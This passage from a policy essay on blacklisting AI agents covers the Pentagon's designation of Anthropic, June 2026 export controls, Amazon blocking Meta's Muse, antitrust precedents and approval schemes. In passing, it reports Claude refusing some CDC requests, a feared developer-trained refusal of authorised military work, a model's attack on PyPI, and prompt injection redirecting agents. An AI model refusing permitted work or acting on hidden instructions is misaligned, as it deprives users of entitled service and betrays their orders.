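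Another weakness of the appeal is that the draft doesn't mention evidence from the provider. The FTC would ask whether the platform's own information supports the refusal. If an impostor had used the agent's name, the platform's records would seem to support the refusal, and only the provider's logs could show the mistake. The Act should require the FTC to consider evidence from both the platform and the provider.

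Users also have an interest in these disputes. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that independent agents could help people find the best deals and check facts. Users lose that help when a platform refuses their agent, but the draft requires the platform to notify only the provider.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted permission for all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it agreed by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.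 At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The formal letters were dated 3 March. Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

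In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said that it received notice on 4 March but did not receive one of the formal determinations until 19 March. By then it had been in court for ten days. A company can hardly answer a decision it hasn't seen, so a list keeper should send its reasons with the notice.

Hegseth had used two laws, which led to two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. She found in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that Anthropic "had no notice or opportunity to respond", which probably violated its right to due process. She also found that the Pentagon had ignored safeguards set by Congress, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures.

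The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The law normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but an agency can exclude the supplier first and hear its response afterwards if national security urgently requires it. TechNet (2026), a trade association, argued in a joint brief with other industry groups that the Pentagon had not followed the required process.

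On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation but sped up the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict. In its order, the court described the question of what kind of urgency justifies a shortened procedure as novel and difficult.

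### Was the Pentagon's fear reasonable?

The government has a serious security case. A military that relies on an AI model can't see why the model does what it does, and it depends on the supplier for each new version. If the supplier objects to some of the military's work, it could train the next version to refuse that work, and the military might find out only in the middle of an operation. A contract gives the military limited protection if it can't check whether the supplier is complying.

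The government also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. At the hearing in May, its lawyer Sharon Swingle spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic and said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar replied that a government that didn't trust Claude could simply stop buying it.

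Judge Lin rejected the government's case on 27 August. She ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the Pentagon had broken the law it relied on, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. She found no urgency that would excuse denying it that chance. The only evidence for the designation was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

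Several facts in the ruling count against the Pentagon. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and had identified no supply-chain risk before March. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Immediately after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here".

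The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military installed it. The government later backed away from this claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Of everything in the case, this mistake best shows why a hearing is valuable, because Anthropic could have corrected it within days. But a hearing is worth much more before someone who has not yet taken a side. One before Hegseth might have changed nothing, since he had already threatened the penalty and the president had announced the outcome.

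The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, as quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep Anthropic's products out of defence work. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for making contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

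On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts applied different laws, as the government stressed in a filing reported in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). They also disagreed about the facts. Lin saw no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, while Katsas thought the Pentagon was entitled to worry about sabotage. The lack of a back door addresses the fear that Anthropic would interfere with a model already in use, but not the fear about how it might train the next one.

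The Pentagon's claim of urgency looks weaker than its claim of risk. On 6 March it ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If it could leave Claude on its systems for up to six months, it could probably have taken two weeks to hear from Anthropic first. If it needed to stop new contracts at once, a temporary freeze would have done that.

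Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but objected to the wider penalties, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The same distinction is useful for a blacklist. A list keeper that asks thousands of shops to refuse an agent should have to hold a hearing, but a shop that stops dealing with the agent shouldn't.

### The export controls of June 2026

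On 12 June 2026, after a report from Amazon, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

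There is a good general argument for acting first in such cases. If a powerful model helps someone break into a hospital or a power company, withdrawing the model later won't undo the damage, whereas lost sales are easier to estimate and partly recoverable. Anthropic's later findings about Mythos 5's attack on PyPI show that models of this kind can do real harm, but not that the June controls were justified on the evidence available then.

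Eighteen days is short compared with the dispute over the Pentagon's designation, but the procedure would have offered little protection if the government had been slower. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on notice, hearings and court review. A company in Anthropic's position can negotiate or bring a constitutional claim, but it has no general right to a decision by a fixed date. Its customers have even less say, although a sudden withdrawal can also disable the products they have built on the model.

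The three factors in *Mathews* would probably favour an immediate stop if the evidence of danger were serious. They also favour showing the company that evidence soon afterwards, especially when it comes from another business. The government might have to withhold a report on a model's weaknesses from the public because it may contain details that would help attackers, but this is a weak reason to withhold it from the developer, who has to fix those weaknesses.

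### Should an agency or a court decide?

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress that would give the government a clearer power to block dangerous models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would make developers wait for the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model.

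Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power the government might use against it, though its experience in 2026 also gives it some reason to want a judge involved.

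Waiting for a court costs something if the model is dangerous, and stopping the model first costs something if it is safe. If a decision takes *T* days, stopping first is better when

*p*·*h*·*T* > (1 − *p*)·*c*·*T*,

where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *h* is the harm it would do each day and *c* is the daily cost of withdrawing a safe model. *T* appears on both sides and cancels out. If a dangerous model would do $40 million of harm a day and withdrawing a safe one would cost $10 million a day, the government should stop it first whenever *p* is above 20%, whether the court takes a week or a year. A faster court still reduces the cost of either choice. As with suspensions, the case for stopping first is much stronger if most of the harm would come at once.

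Courts can also act quickly. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, and the order normally expires after 14 days. Requiring a judge's approval would therefore still allow a quick stop. The standard of proof in Anthropic's draft is more restrictive than that requirement. A model with a 30% chance of causing a disaster next year might not pose an "imminent" risk, so a judge might have to let it stay on the market.

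A judge may also be a weaker check than Anthropic hopes. The D.C. Circuit's majority deferred heavily to the Pentagon on a question of national security, and judges could do the same for a regulator with technical expertise. They would still make the regulator put its evidence in writing before the stop, which the Pentagon did not do for two of its three actions.

The EU lets an authority act first but gives the company more procedural rights. Article 79 of the AI Act covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It works as follows:

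1. A national authority that has good reason to suspect such a risk evaluates the system.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country. It informs the European Commission and the other member states, and includes the company's arguments.
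4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take suitable action too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification.

A 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks adds the right to a hearing. The authority must state its exact grounds and explain how the company can challenge them. Before it acts, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the danger is too urgent, the authority can act at once but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision. The AI Act extends these rights to providers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission can ask to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

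A list keeper could adopt the ten-day rule and the emergency exception almost unchanged. It should be more careful with the rule that a measure counts as justified if nobody objects. National authorities have staff who can examine one another's decisions, but a shop has little reason to spend time defending an agent it has never dealt with. If the list keeper treated the shops' silence as agreement, it would confirm nearly every listing, including false ones.

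## Could a blacklist be used to shut out competitors?

A blacklist could be used to shut out competitors, most easily if the companies that supply the evidence also decide who goes on the list. Large shops, platforms, network companies and AI developers see the most agent activity, but many of them sell agents or lose money when customers use someone else's. US law offers some protection. Competitors who agree to shut out a rival can break antitrust law, and a company that falsely calls a rival's software a threat may have to pay damages.

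### Amazon's block on Muse

When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026, it complained that Muse hid its identity and stored login details. Meta also hadn't told Amazon that Muse would shop there, according to a GeekWire report quoted in Gruber's *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesman as saying that such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The demand for openness is reasonable, because a shop that can't recognise an agent can't limit it or look it up on a blacklist.

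Meta's assurance that Muse never sees passwords depends on keeping them in a separate storage system in Meta's cloud. TechSpot thinks Amazon's account partly contradicts this, but both could be true, since Meta can store a password that Muse can't read. Customers mainly need to know how well Meta protects the stored passwords, and they can't tell from either company's statement.

Meta replied that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it, according to Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. Gruber similarly argues that Amazon wouldn't stop a human assistant he sent to buy something there. But he suspects that Meta keeps other companies' agents out of Instagram and Facebook.

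Amazon also has commercial reasons for the block. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, and a shopping agent can skip ads and sponsored listings, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Injunction Could Change the Future of Agentic Commerce* points out. In May Amazon put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). It is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon would therefore gain from blocking even a safe agent, though this doesn't prove that the security concerns are a pretext.

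A simple model shows how advertising can change a shop's judgement. Suppose a shop earns *s* on a sale, and a rogue agent would cost it *H*. If the shop refuses an agent, a share *k* of the customers come back and buy in person, and each of them also brings in *a* of advertising revenue. Refusing then pays when

*p* > [*s* − *k*·(*s* + *a*)] / *H*,

where *p* is the probability that the agent is rogue. Let *s* be $4 and *H* be $400, and suppose half of the customers come back. A shop without advertising should refuse an agent that it thinks has more than a 0.5% chance of being rogue. If each returning customer is worth $3 in advertising, the threshold falls to 0.125%. At $4 or more, the shop does better by refusing every agent, however safe.

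The effect depends heavily on *k*. If only one customer in ten comes back, $3 of advertising lowers the threshold only from 0.9% to about 0.8%. Meta in effect claims that *k* is low, which is probably true of a small shop and much less true of Amazon. Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, expects little effect on Amazon's total sales, since few people yet buy through agents. The platforms with the most evidence about agents may therefore also lose least by refusing them for commercial reasons.

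Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreements with Meta that let Muse shop on their sites, according to The Verge's report on Slashdot. These agreements weaken any claim that Muse is too dangerous for shops in general, though the retailers may have negotiated conditions that Amazon never got.

### Yelp's price for admission

Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, told TechCrunch in October that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Neely suggests this could be "a price list, not a principle". Yelp has a fair case for charging, because its reviews are its main asset and an agent that reads them for a user may leave Yelp with no visitor to show ads to.

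Yelp gives paying customers a good deal of access. OpenAI licenses Yelp's content, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Licenses Content From Yelp, Seems To Be Building Ad Network* (2026). Since August, people have been able to book tables and join waiting lists through Yelp without leaving ChatGPT (PYMNTS, *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT*, 2026). Yelp also has its own AI products, including one that answers enquiries for movers, roofers and plumbers (Rijo, *Yelp charges $30 a month for AI agent*, 2026). It serves businesses, so it doesn't compete directly with an assistant that looks for a plumber, but the two would represent opposite sides in the same conversation.

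An agent that hasn't paid Yelp is not dangerous, and a shared blacklist should never include it for that reason. The case is harder if the agent gets around Yelp's block and uses the site without paying. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each website publish its rules in a file that agents can read, and concentrate its blocking on "rule-breaking" agents. That would work well for a single site, but on a shared list it would let a platform use a commercial rule to get competitors blacklisted. The platform could ban every rival's agent, wait for one to get past the block, and report it for evasion.

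Evading an explicit block, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing, is still worth recording. But the entry should say which rule the agent broke, so that a bank can treat an agent that dodged a licence fee differently from one that stole money. The list keeper should also ask whether the platform would admit any outside agent on reasonable terms. If it wouldn't, the evasion is much weaker evidence of how the agent would behave at a shop that welcomes agents.

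### When does a joint refusal break antitrust law?

Amazon and Yelp each acted alone. US law generally lets a company choose whom to deal with, with narrow exceptions for monopolists. It is stricter about agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. Courts automatically, or *per se*, condemn some joint refusals to deal. They judge the rest under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

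The Supreme Court ruled on a blacklist in *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914). Lumber retailers circulated the names of wholesalers that had competed with them by selling directly to consumers. No retailer had promised to stop buying from a listed wholesaler, but the Court still found the scheme illegal because its natural effect and evident purpose were to make retailers do so.

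Eleven years later, in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States*, the Court let cement makers exchange information about customers who were behind on their payments and builders who seemed to be cheating on contracts. The information helped to prevent fraud, and the cement makers had not agreed on how to treat the people named. Banks that share records of thefts by agents and each decide what to do would look like the cement makers, but five makers of shopping agents that circulate the name of a sixth to the shops they all depend on would look much more like the lumber retailers.

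*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned exclusion without a hearing. Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that relied on private telephone lines to members of the Exchange. In February 1959 the Exchange told its members to disconnect the lines. It gave Silver no warning and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled for Silver by seven votes to two. It said such joint action would ordinarily be illegal per se. Congress had given exchanges a duty to police their members, which could have excused disconnecting the lines, but nothing in that duty required the Exchange to act without notice or a hearing.

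A group that blacklists an agent without a hearing does not necessarily break the law under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985). In that case, about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest owned a purchasing cooperative. They expelled one member, Pacific, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices as before, but lost its share of the profits, which had been worth about $10,000 in its last year.

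The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. In *Silver*, a hearing had mattered because the Exchange was relying on its special powers under securities law. A joint refusal is more likely to be illegal per se when:

- the companies act to disadvantage a competitor
- they cut it off from something it needs in order to compete
- they hold a dominant position in the market
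- they have no plausible argument that the refusal makes the market work better.

Pacific had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled anything essential, so the lower courts had to judge the expulsion by its effects.

The most important question about a blacklist of agents is probably how much of the market follows it. A shopping agent blacklisted by three small shops can still buy elsewhere, but it can buy very little if the companies that handle most card payments agree to refuse it. Under the rule of reason, a real record of theft would count in the payment companies' favour. Their case would be weaker if a spending limit would have prevented the theft just as well, and weaker still if some of them sold shopping agents.

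Fair hearings are also not a complete defence, because they don't protect a list whose purpose is to exclude a rival. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the Guild even though it had its own trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy.

### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

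The closest precedent for a blacklist of software is a dispute between two security companies. Malwarebytes sells a program that finds and isolates unwanted software on a customer's computer. Enigma Software sells a competing product called SpyHunter. In October 2016 Malwarebytes revised its criteria and began flagging SpyHunter and another Enigma program as "potentially unwanted programs" and "threats". Enigma sued, alleging that its programs were safe and that Malwarebytes wanted to drive away Enigma's customers.

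Malwarebytes relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies that give people tools to filter out material they consider obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A federal district court agreed and dismissed the case. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. The majority held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a company blocks to harm a competitor. The dissenting judge thought the wording was broad enough to protect Malwarebytes, whatever its motives.

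The district court then dismissed the case again because it considered the labels opinions, and US law on false advertising covers only statements of fact. In June 2023 the Ninth Circuit disagreed in part, again by two votes to one. It held that when a security company calls a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat", customers will take that as a claim that can be checked, so the competitor can sue if it is false. The court considered "potentially unwanted program" an opinion, because whether someone might not want a program is subjective.

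Neither ruling decided whether Enigma's programs were threats, because the judges had to assume at that stage that Enigma's allegations were true. More than six years after Enigma sued, no court had examined the evidence. Judge Patrick Bumatay warned in his 2023 dissent that security companies could now face lawsuits whenever a court disagreed with how they had classified a program. That is a serious problem, because if every listing could lead to years in court, a small list keeper might leave out dangerous agents whose operators have good lawyers.

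The 2019 ruling depended on the companies being competitors. A list keeper that doesn't sell agents would have a better claim to immunity, though it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as "material" under Section 230.

The 2023 ruling also gives a list keeper a reason to choose vague labels, because "caution" is safer in court than "threat". But, as in *TransUnion*, a softer label can do much the same harm, and it gives the operator nothing specific to disprove. A precise entry, such as "On 3 May this agent sent $900 to an account its user had not approved", is better for everyone except a careless list keeper, because it states a fact that the operator can contest with its own records. If the statement is true, it is not false advertising, even if a competitor publishes it.

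### The AI AGENT Act's equal-access rules

Lawsuits come after the damage. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would instead require large platforms to let competing agents in. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that the drafters wanted to stop platforms from restricting competitors' agents and pushing people towards their own. The rules in the June draft, published by Senator Warner's office, work as follows:

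- **Fair terms.** The platform must maintain an interface that agents can use on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" terms. It may charge agents that make unusually heavy use of it, but the fees must be in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.
- **Functional equivalence.** If the platform connects its own agent to its service, it must offer competing agents an equivalent connection.
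- **No sabotage by redesign.** The platform may not change the interface or its terms in a way that unreasonably denies access, if that is either the purpose or a substantial effect of the change.
- **Independent certifiers.** The FTC may not recognise a certifier that a single platform or agent provider owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue.

Amazon's policy of refusing all outside agents would almost certainly break the fair-terms rule. If Alexa for Shopping could fill a basket and pay for it, Muse would be entitled to a connection that let it do the same, but not to a place in Amazon's search bar, which may be worth more.

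The Act would be harder to apply to Yelp, because the Act's threshold is 50 million US customers or subscribers and it is unclear whether people who read Yelp's reviews without an account count towards it. If they did, Yelp could probably charge heavy users for the cost of serving them, but not for the commercial value of its reviews. That would be a large change, and Yelp could reasonably complain that other companies would profit from content it had collected.

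The redesign rule is stronger than it looks because the FTC would not have to prove a motive. In *Enigma*, the immunity question depended on why Malwarebytes had blocked its competitor, which is hard to establish without internal emails. Under the draft, a change that shut out most competing agents for no good reason would be a violation even if nobody had meant to exclude them.

The rule on certifiers only covers revenue from any single company, so a certifier could get half its money from each of two platforms without getting a majority from either. Those platforms might share an interest in keeping new agents out. A cap on the combined share from all platforms and agent providers would close this gap, but the certifier would then need another source of funding.

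A larger weakness is that the independence rule doesn't apply to the platforms, which would set their own privacy and security standards and make the initial decision on whether an agent met them. The standards must be reasonably necessary to address a threat, and the FTC would publish them. A provider refused on these grounds could appeal, but one refused for alleged fraud could not. The draft doesn't clearly require a platform to test its own agent against the same standards. It should, and the platform should publish both sets of results, because it is hard to justify excluding Muse for failing a standard that Alexa also fails.

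### Would equal access make attacks easier?

Every connection that lets an honest agent into an account could also let in a hijacked one. Suppose a popular agent has two million users, each of whom has authorised it on five platforms. An attacker who took control of the agent's servers could reach ten million accounts. Even a platform that would rather admit no outside agents would have to prepare for such an attack, and its customers would suffer if it didn't.

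In the draft, Goodman calls for reliable records of what an agent did, a way for users to cut it off, and privacy and security controls better than the best now available. Goodman also notes that the EU has struggled to enforce similar duties against Apple and Meta under its Digital Markets Act.

The usual reply is that agents are already getting in, by worse means. In *If you block an AI agent*, Ginzburg (2026) describes a test in which Encore AI, the agent company he runs, sent agents that openly identified themselves to more than 1,500 organisations. About 26% blocked them, and only 1% let customers approve an agent for a limited task and withdraw the approval later. Ginzburg argues that such defences "filter for honesty rather than for risk", because an agent that has a customer's password and doesn't identify itself can often get through. He has a commercial interest in the argument,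 but the banks' experience in October supports him on this point.

A password usually gives access to the whole account. The connections in the draft would give an agent a defined scope, and the user could revoke its access at any time. They could be safer than what people do now, if the limits work. Under the draft, an agent also gets no more access than its user has, but this limit offers little protection at a bank, where the user can empty the account.

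The objection seems stronger against the draft's timetable than against equal access itself. Platforms would have to give competitors full documentation of their interfaces within 120 days of the Act becoming law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have 180 days, about two months longer, to identify the technical standards for limiting and revoking an agent's access. It would be safer to identify those standards first and to start with connections that let agents read information but not make payments.

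### Who should keep the list?

The table compares four possible list keepers.

| List keeper | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sells no agents, but politicians and large companies can put pressure on it | Usually weeks or months, faster in an emergency | Courts can usually review its decisions |
| Industry body | Its members may compete with the listed agent | Days or weeks, if a committee has to agree | Antitrust and defamation suits, but outsiders have no vote |
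| Network company | Sells blocking tools, and may want agents as customers | Minutes | Its customers can leave, but a listed operator may have no contract with it |
| Open registry | No owner to favour anyone, but rivals can post accusations cheaply | Seconds | There may be nobody to correct an entry or pay damages |

A regulator can act on a competitor's word, even though it looks like the most neutral option. In June the Commerce Department moved against two of Anthropic's models after a report from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also makes its own AI agents. A company that asks the US government to act against a rival is generally immune from antitrust claims over the request, even if its motives are selfish, unless the request is a sham. Goodman also doubts that the FTC can still be independent, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president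 may dismiss its commissioners.

Industry bodies have the expertise to run a blacklist, but companies can misuse these bodies against competitors, as happened in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. One of its vice presidents was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the engineering society's safety code. When a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer, he helped write a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The committee's chairman replied in a way that made them sound unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme.

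A vote of all the members is not much safer. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. SAFE, the proposed incident-reporting scheme, would be open to the same tactics if it began listing agents, because many of its backers sell AI products.

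Cloudflare is the obvious network company to worry about, and its allowlist has already drawn this kind of criticism. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signed requests are the right technology but objects that Cloudflare writes the policy, checks the agents and sells the results. Cloudflare also requires a minimum amount of traffic for an agent to join the allowlist and removes agents that become inactive, so new and specialised agents start at a disadvantage. Nemethi wants a neutral directory instead. Cloudflare answers in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that signatures let each publisher decide which agents to admit. Signatures do allow this, but a ready-made list leaves less of the decision to publishers, because most will accept it without looking at it.

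An open registry would not depend on one company, but someone could easily fill it with fake reviews, which cost less than a cent each on the ERC-8004 registries. It is better used for storing signed evidence than for deciding what the evidence proves.

The best arrangement is probably for an independent non-profit, somewhat like Spamhaus, to judge the cases, for network companies to distribute its decisions within minutes, and for a court or regulator to hear appeals. The services that use the list should pay for most of it, since they want protection from rogue agents and few of them sell agents. Large platforms such as Amazon do sell them, so no single company should contribute more than a small share.

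### Safeguards against abuse

Published criteria make selective enforcement easier to spot. The list keeper should also publish how many of its listings are for agents made by its funders. Suppose funders make 60% of the agents in use but only five of the 50 on the list. If their agents behaved as well as everyone else's, about 30 of the 50 would be theirs. The gap would not prove bias, because the funders' agents might be better, but someone independent should then check the complaints the list keeper rejected.

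*Hydrolevel* shows why the accuser must not also be the judge. A company that competes with the accused should be able to submit evidence, because it may be the only witness, but it should not vote on the decision or help draft it. The operator should know who made the accusation. Reviewers could also see the logs with the product names removed, though an experienced reviewer might still recognise some agents. The outside record needed for a full listing should come from someone who doesn't gain if the agent disappears.

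Each service that uses the list should decide for itself how to respond to a listing. This reduces the antitrust risk, as it did for the cement makers, and lets a shop keep dealing with an agent it knows well. It also makes the list less effective, since a listed agent can look for services that still accept it. Most services will have their own reasons to refuse an agent listed for theft or hacking, so they hardly need an agreement to do so.

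Site owners need a real choice about whether to use the blacklist. If a network company turns it on for every customer and hides the setting, thousands of websites will refuse an agent without their owners having chosen to. The company could leave blocking on by default for agents that steal or break into systems, where the case for acting quickly is strongest, and ask site owners whether to block other listed agents.

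## Would approving agents in advance or limiting what they can do work better?

Approval and limits usually handle unfamiliar agents better than a blacklist does. A shop that relies only on a blacklist admits every agent it doesn't recognize, including a listed one returning under a new name. Requiring approval closes that gap but keeps honest newcomers waiting. Limits on spending and access reduce the damage an agent can do, and nobody has to judge whether it is trustworthy. But neither approval nor limits will warn other services about an agent that has already done harm, so there is still a good case for a blacklist.

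### Two unfamiliar agents at a bookshop

Suppose two agents arrive at an online bookshop on the same day. The first is a harmless agent that a student built to find second-hand textbooks. The second is a reckless shopping agent that a list keeper blacklisted last month. Its operator has since reset its identity, so the shop doesn't recognise it.

With a blacklist, the shop admits both the student's agent and the reckless one immediately. With an allowlist, it refuses both until somebody approves them. If approval takes six weeks and the approver recognises the reckless agent's operator, the allowlist would lose the shop $50 of profit a week from the student's agent during that time, but spare it the $5,000 in refunds that the reckless one would cost. The shop could also admit unfamiliar agents with tight limits for the first six weeks, which would halve its profit from the student's agent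 but cap its loss from the reckless one at $100.

| What the shop does | Profit lost on the harmless agent | Loss from the reckless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a blacklist | $0 | $5,000 |
| Uses an allowlist | $300 | $0 |
| Admits newcomers with limits | $150 | $100 |

On these figures, the blacklist is cheapest if fewer than about 3% of unfamiliar agents are reckless, limits are cheapest between there and 60%, and the allowlist is cheapest above 60%. If the approver failed to recognise the operator, the allowlist would only delay the $5,000 loss by six weeks.

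Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that people can still cooperate when new identities are easy to create, if newcomers accept poor treatment at first. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) turns this into a rule that a new identity should be worth less than a damaged one, because otherwise anyone with a bad record would start again. This would disadvantage the student, whose agent would begin with less trust than one that had already misbehaved.

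Many websites now refuse well-known bots but admit unknown ones, which is nearly the opposite of approving agents in advance. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measured how websites treated visitors using different names. When the visits came from a campus connection, sites refused declared AI agents 18 to 28% of the time and an unknown research bot only 6% of the time. They refused visitors using the names of search crawlers about as often as AI agents, so most were probably blocking familiar bot names rather than AI in particular. This gives operators a reason to choose an unfamiliar name, which makes an identity reset more attractive.

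### What do approval schemes check?

Card companies run some of the most developed schemes. Visa recognises only agents that pass its vetting for trust and reliability, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that an approved agent then signs its requests, much as in Web Bot Auth. Mastercard also requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay for their users. These schemes do for payments roughly what Cloudflare's allowlist does for web traffic, and registration under the AI AGENT Act would work similarly for access to large platforms. But a valid signature doesn't show that the agent understood its user, or that a hidden instruction on a web page hasn't changed the order.

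AIUC-1, a certification launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), looks more closely at how an agent behaves. It has more than 50 controls, covers risks such as prompt injection and repeats its technical tests every quarter. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence but sees several weaknesses. The vendor picks the auditor and decides which agent and tools the audit covers. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would have to pay for losses. This incentive is real, but it applies only to the kinds of harm that the insurance covers.

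An AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. A large company can plan for that, but the student might give up. Alternatively, an established member could vouch for a newcomer, staking some of their own reputation and losing it if the newcomer cheats. The scientific publishing proposal prefers this to entry fees. Vouching costs the student no money, but it favours people who already know an established member.

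The security company SecureAuth offers advice rather than approval. Its Agent Trust Registry gives each agent a trust score, describes its identity and governance controls, and recommends how to use it safely (SecureAuth, 2026). An unofficial copy of the registry from May 2026 lists 159 agents in four risk levels, based on how well protected they are and how much they can reach. Claude Code and OpenClaw are both rated "high". The scores come with a disclaimer that they are not an endorsement or certification.

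Such a registry can help an employer decide whether its staff may use a product. It is much less useful to a shop that wants to know about a particular visitor, because Claude Code has the same score whether a careful programmer or a spy is using it. SecureAuth also sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the risks.

### Limits that need no judgement of character

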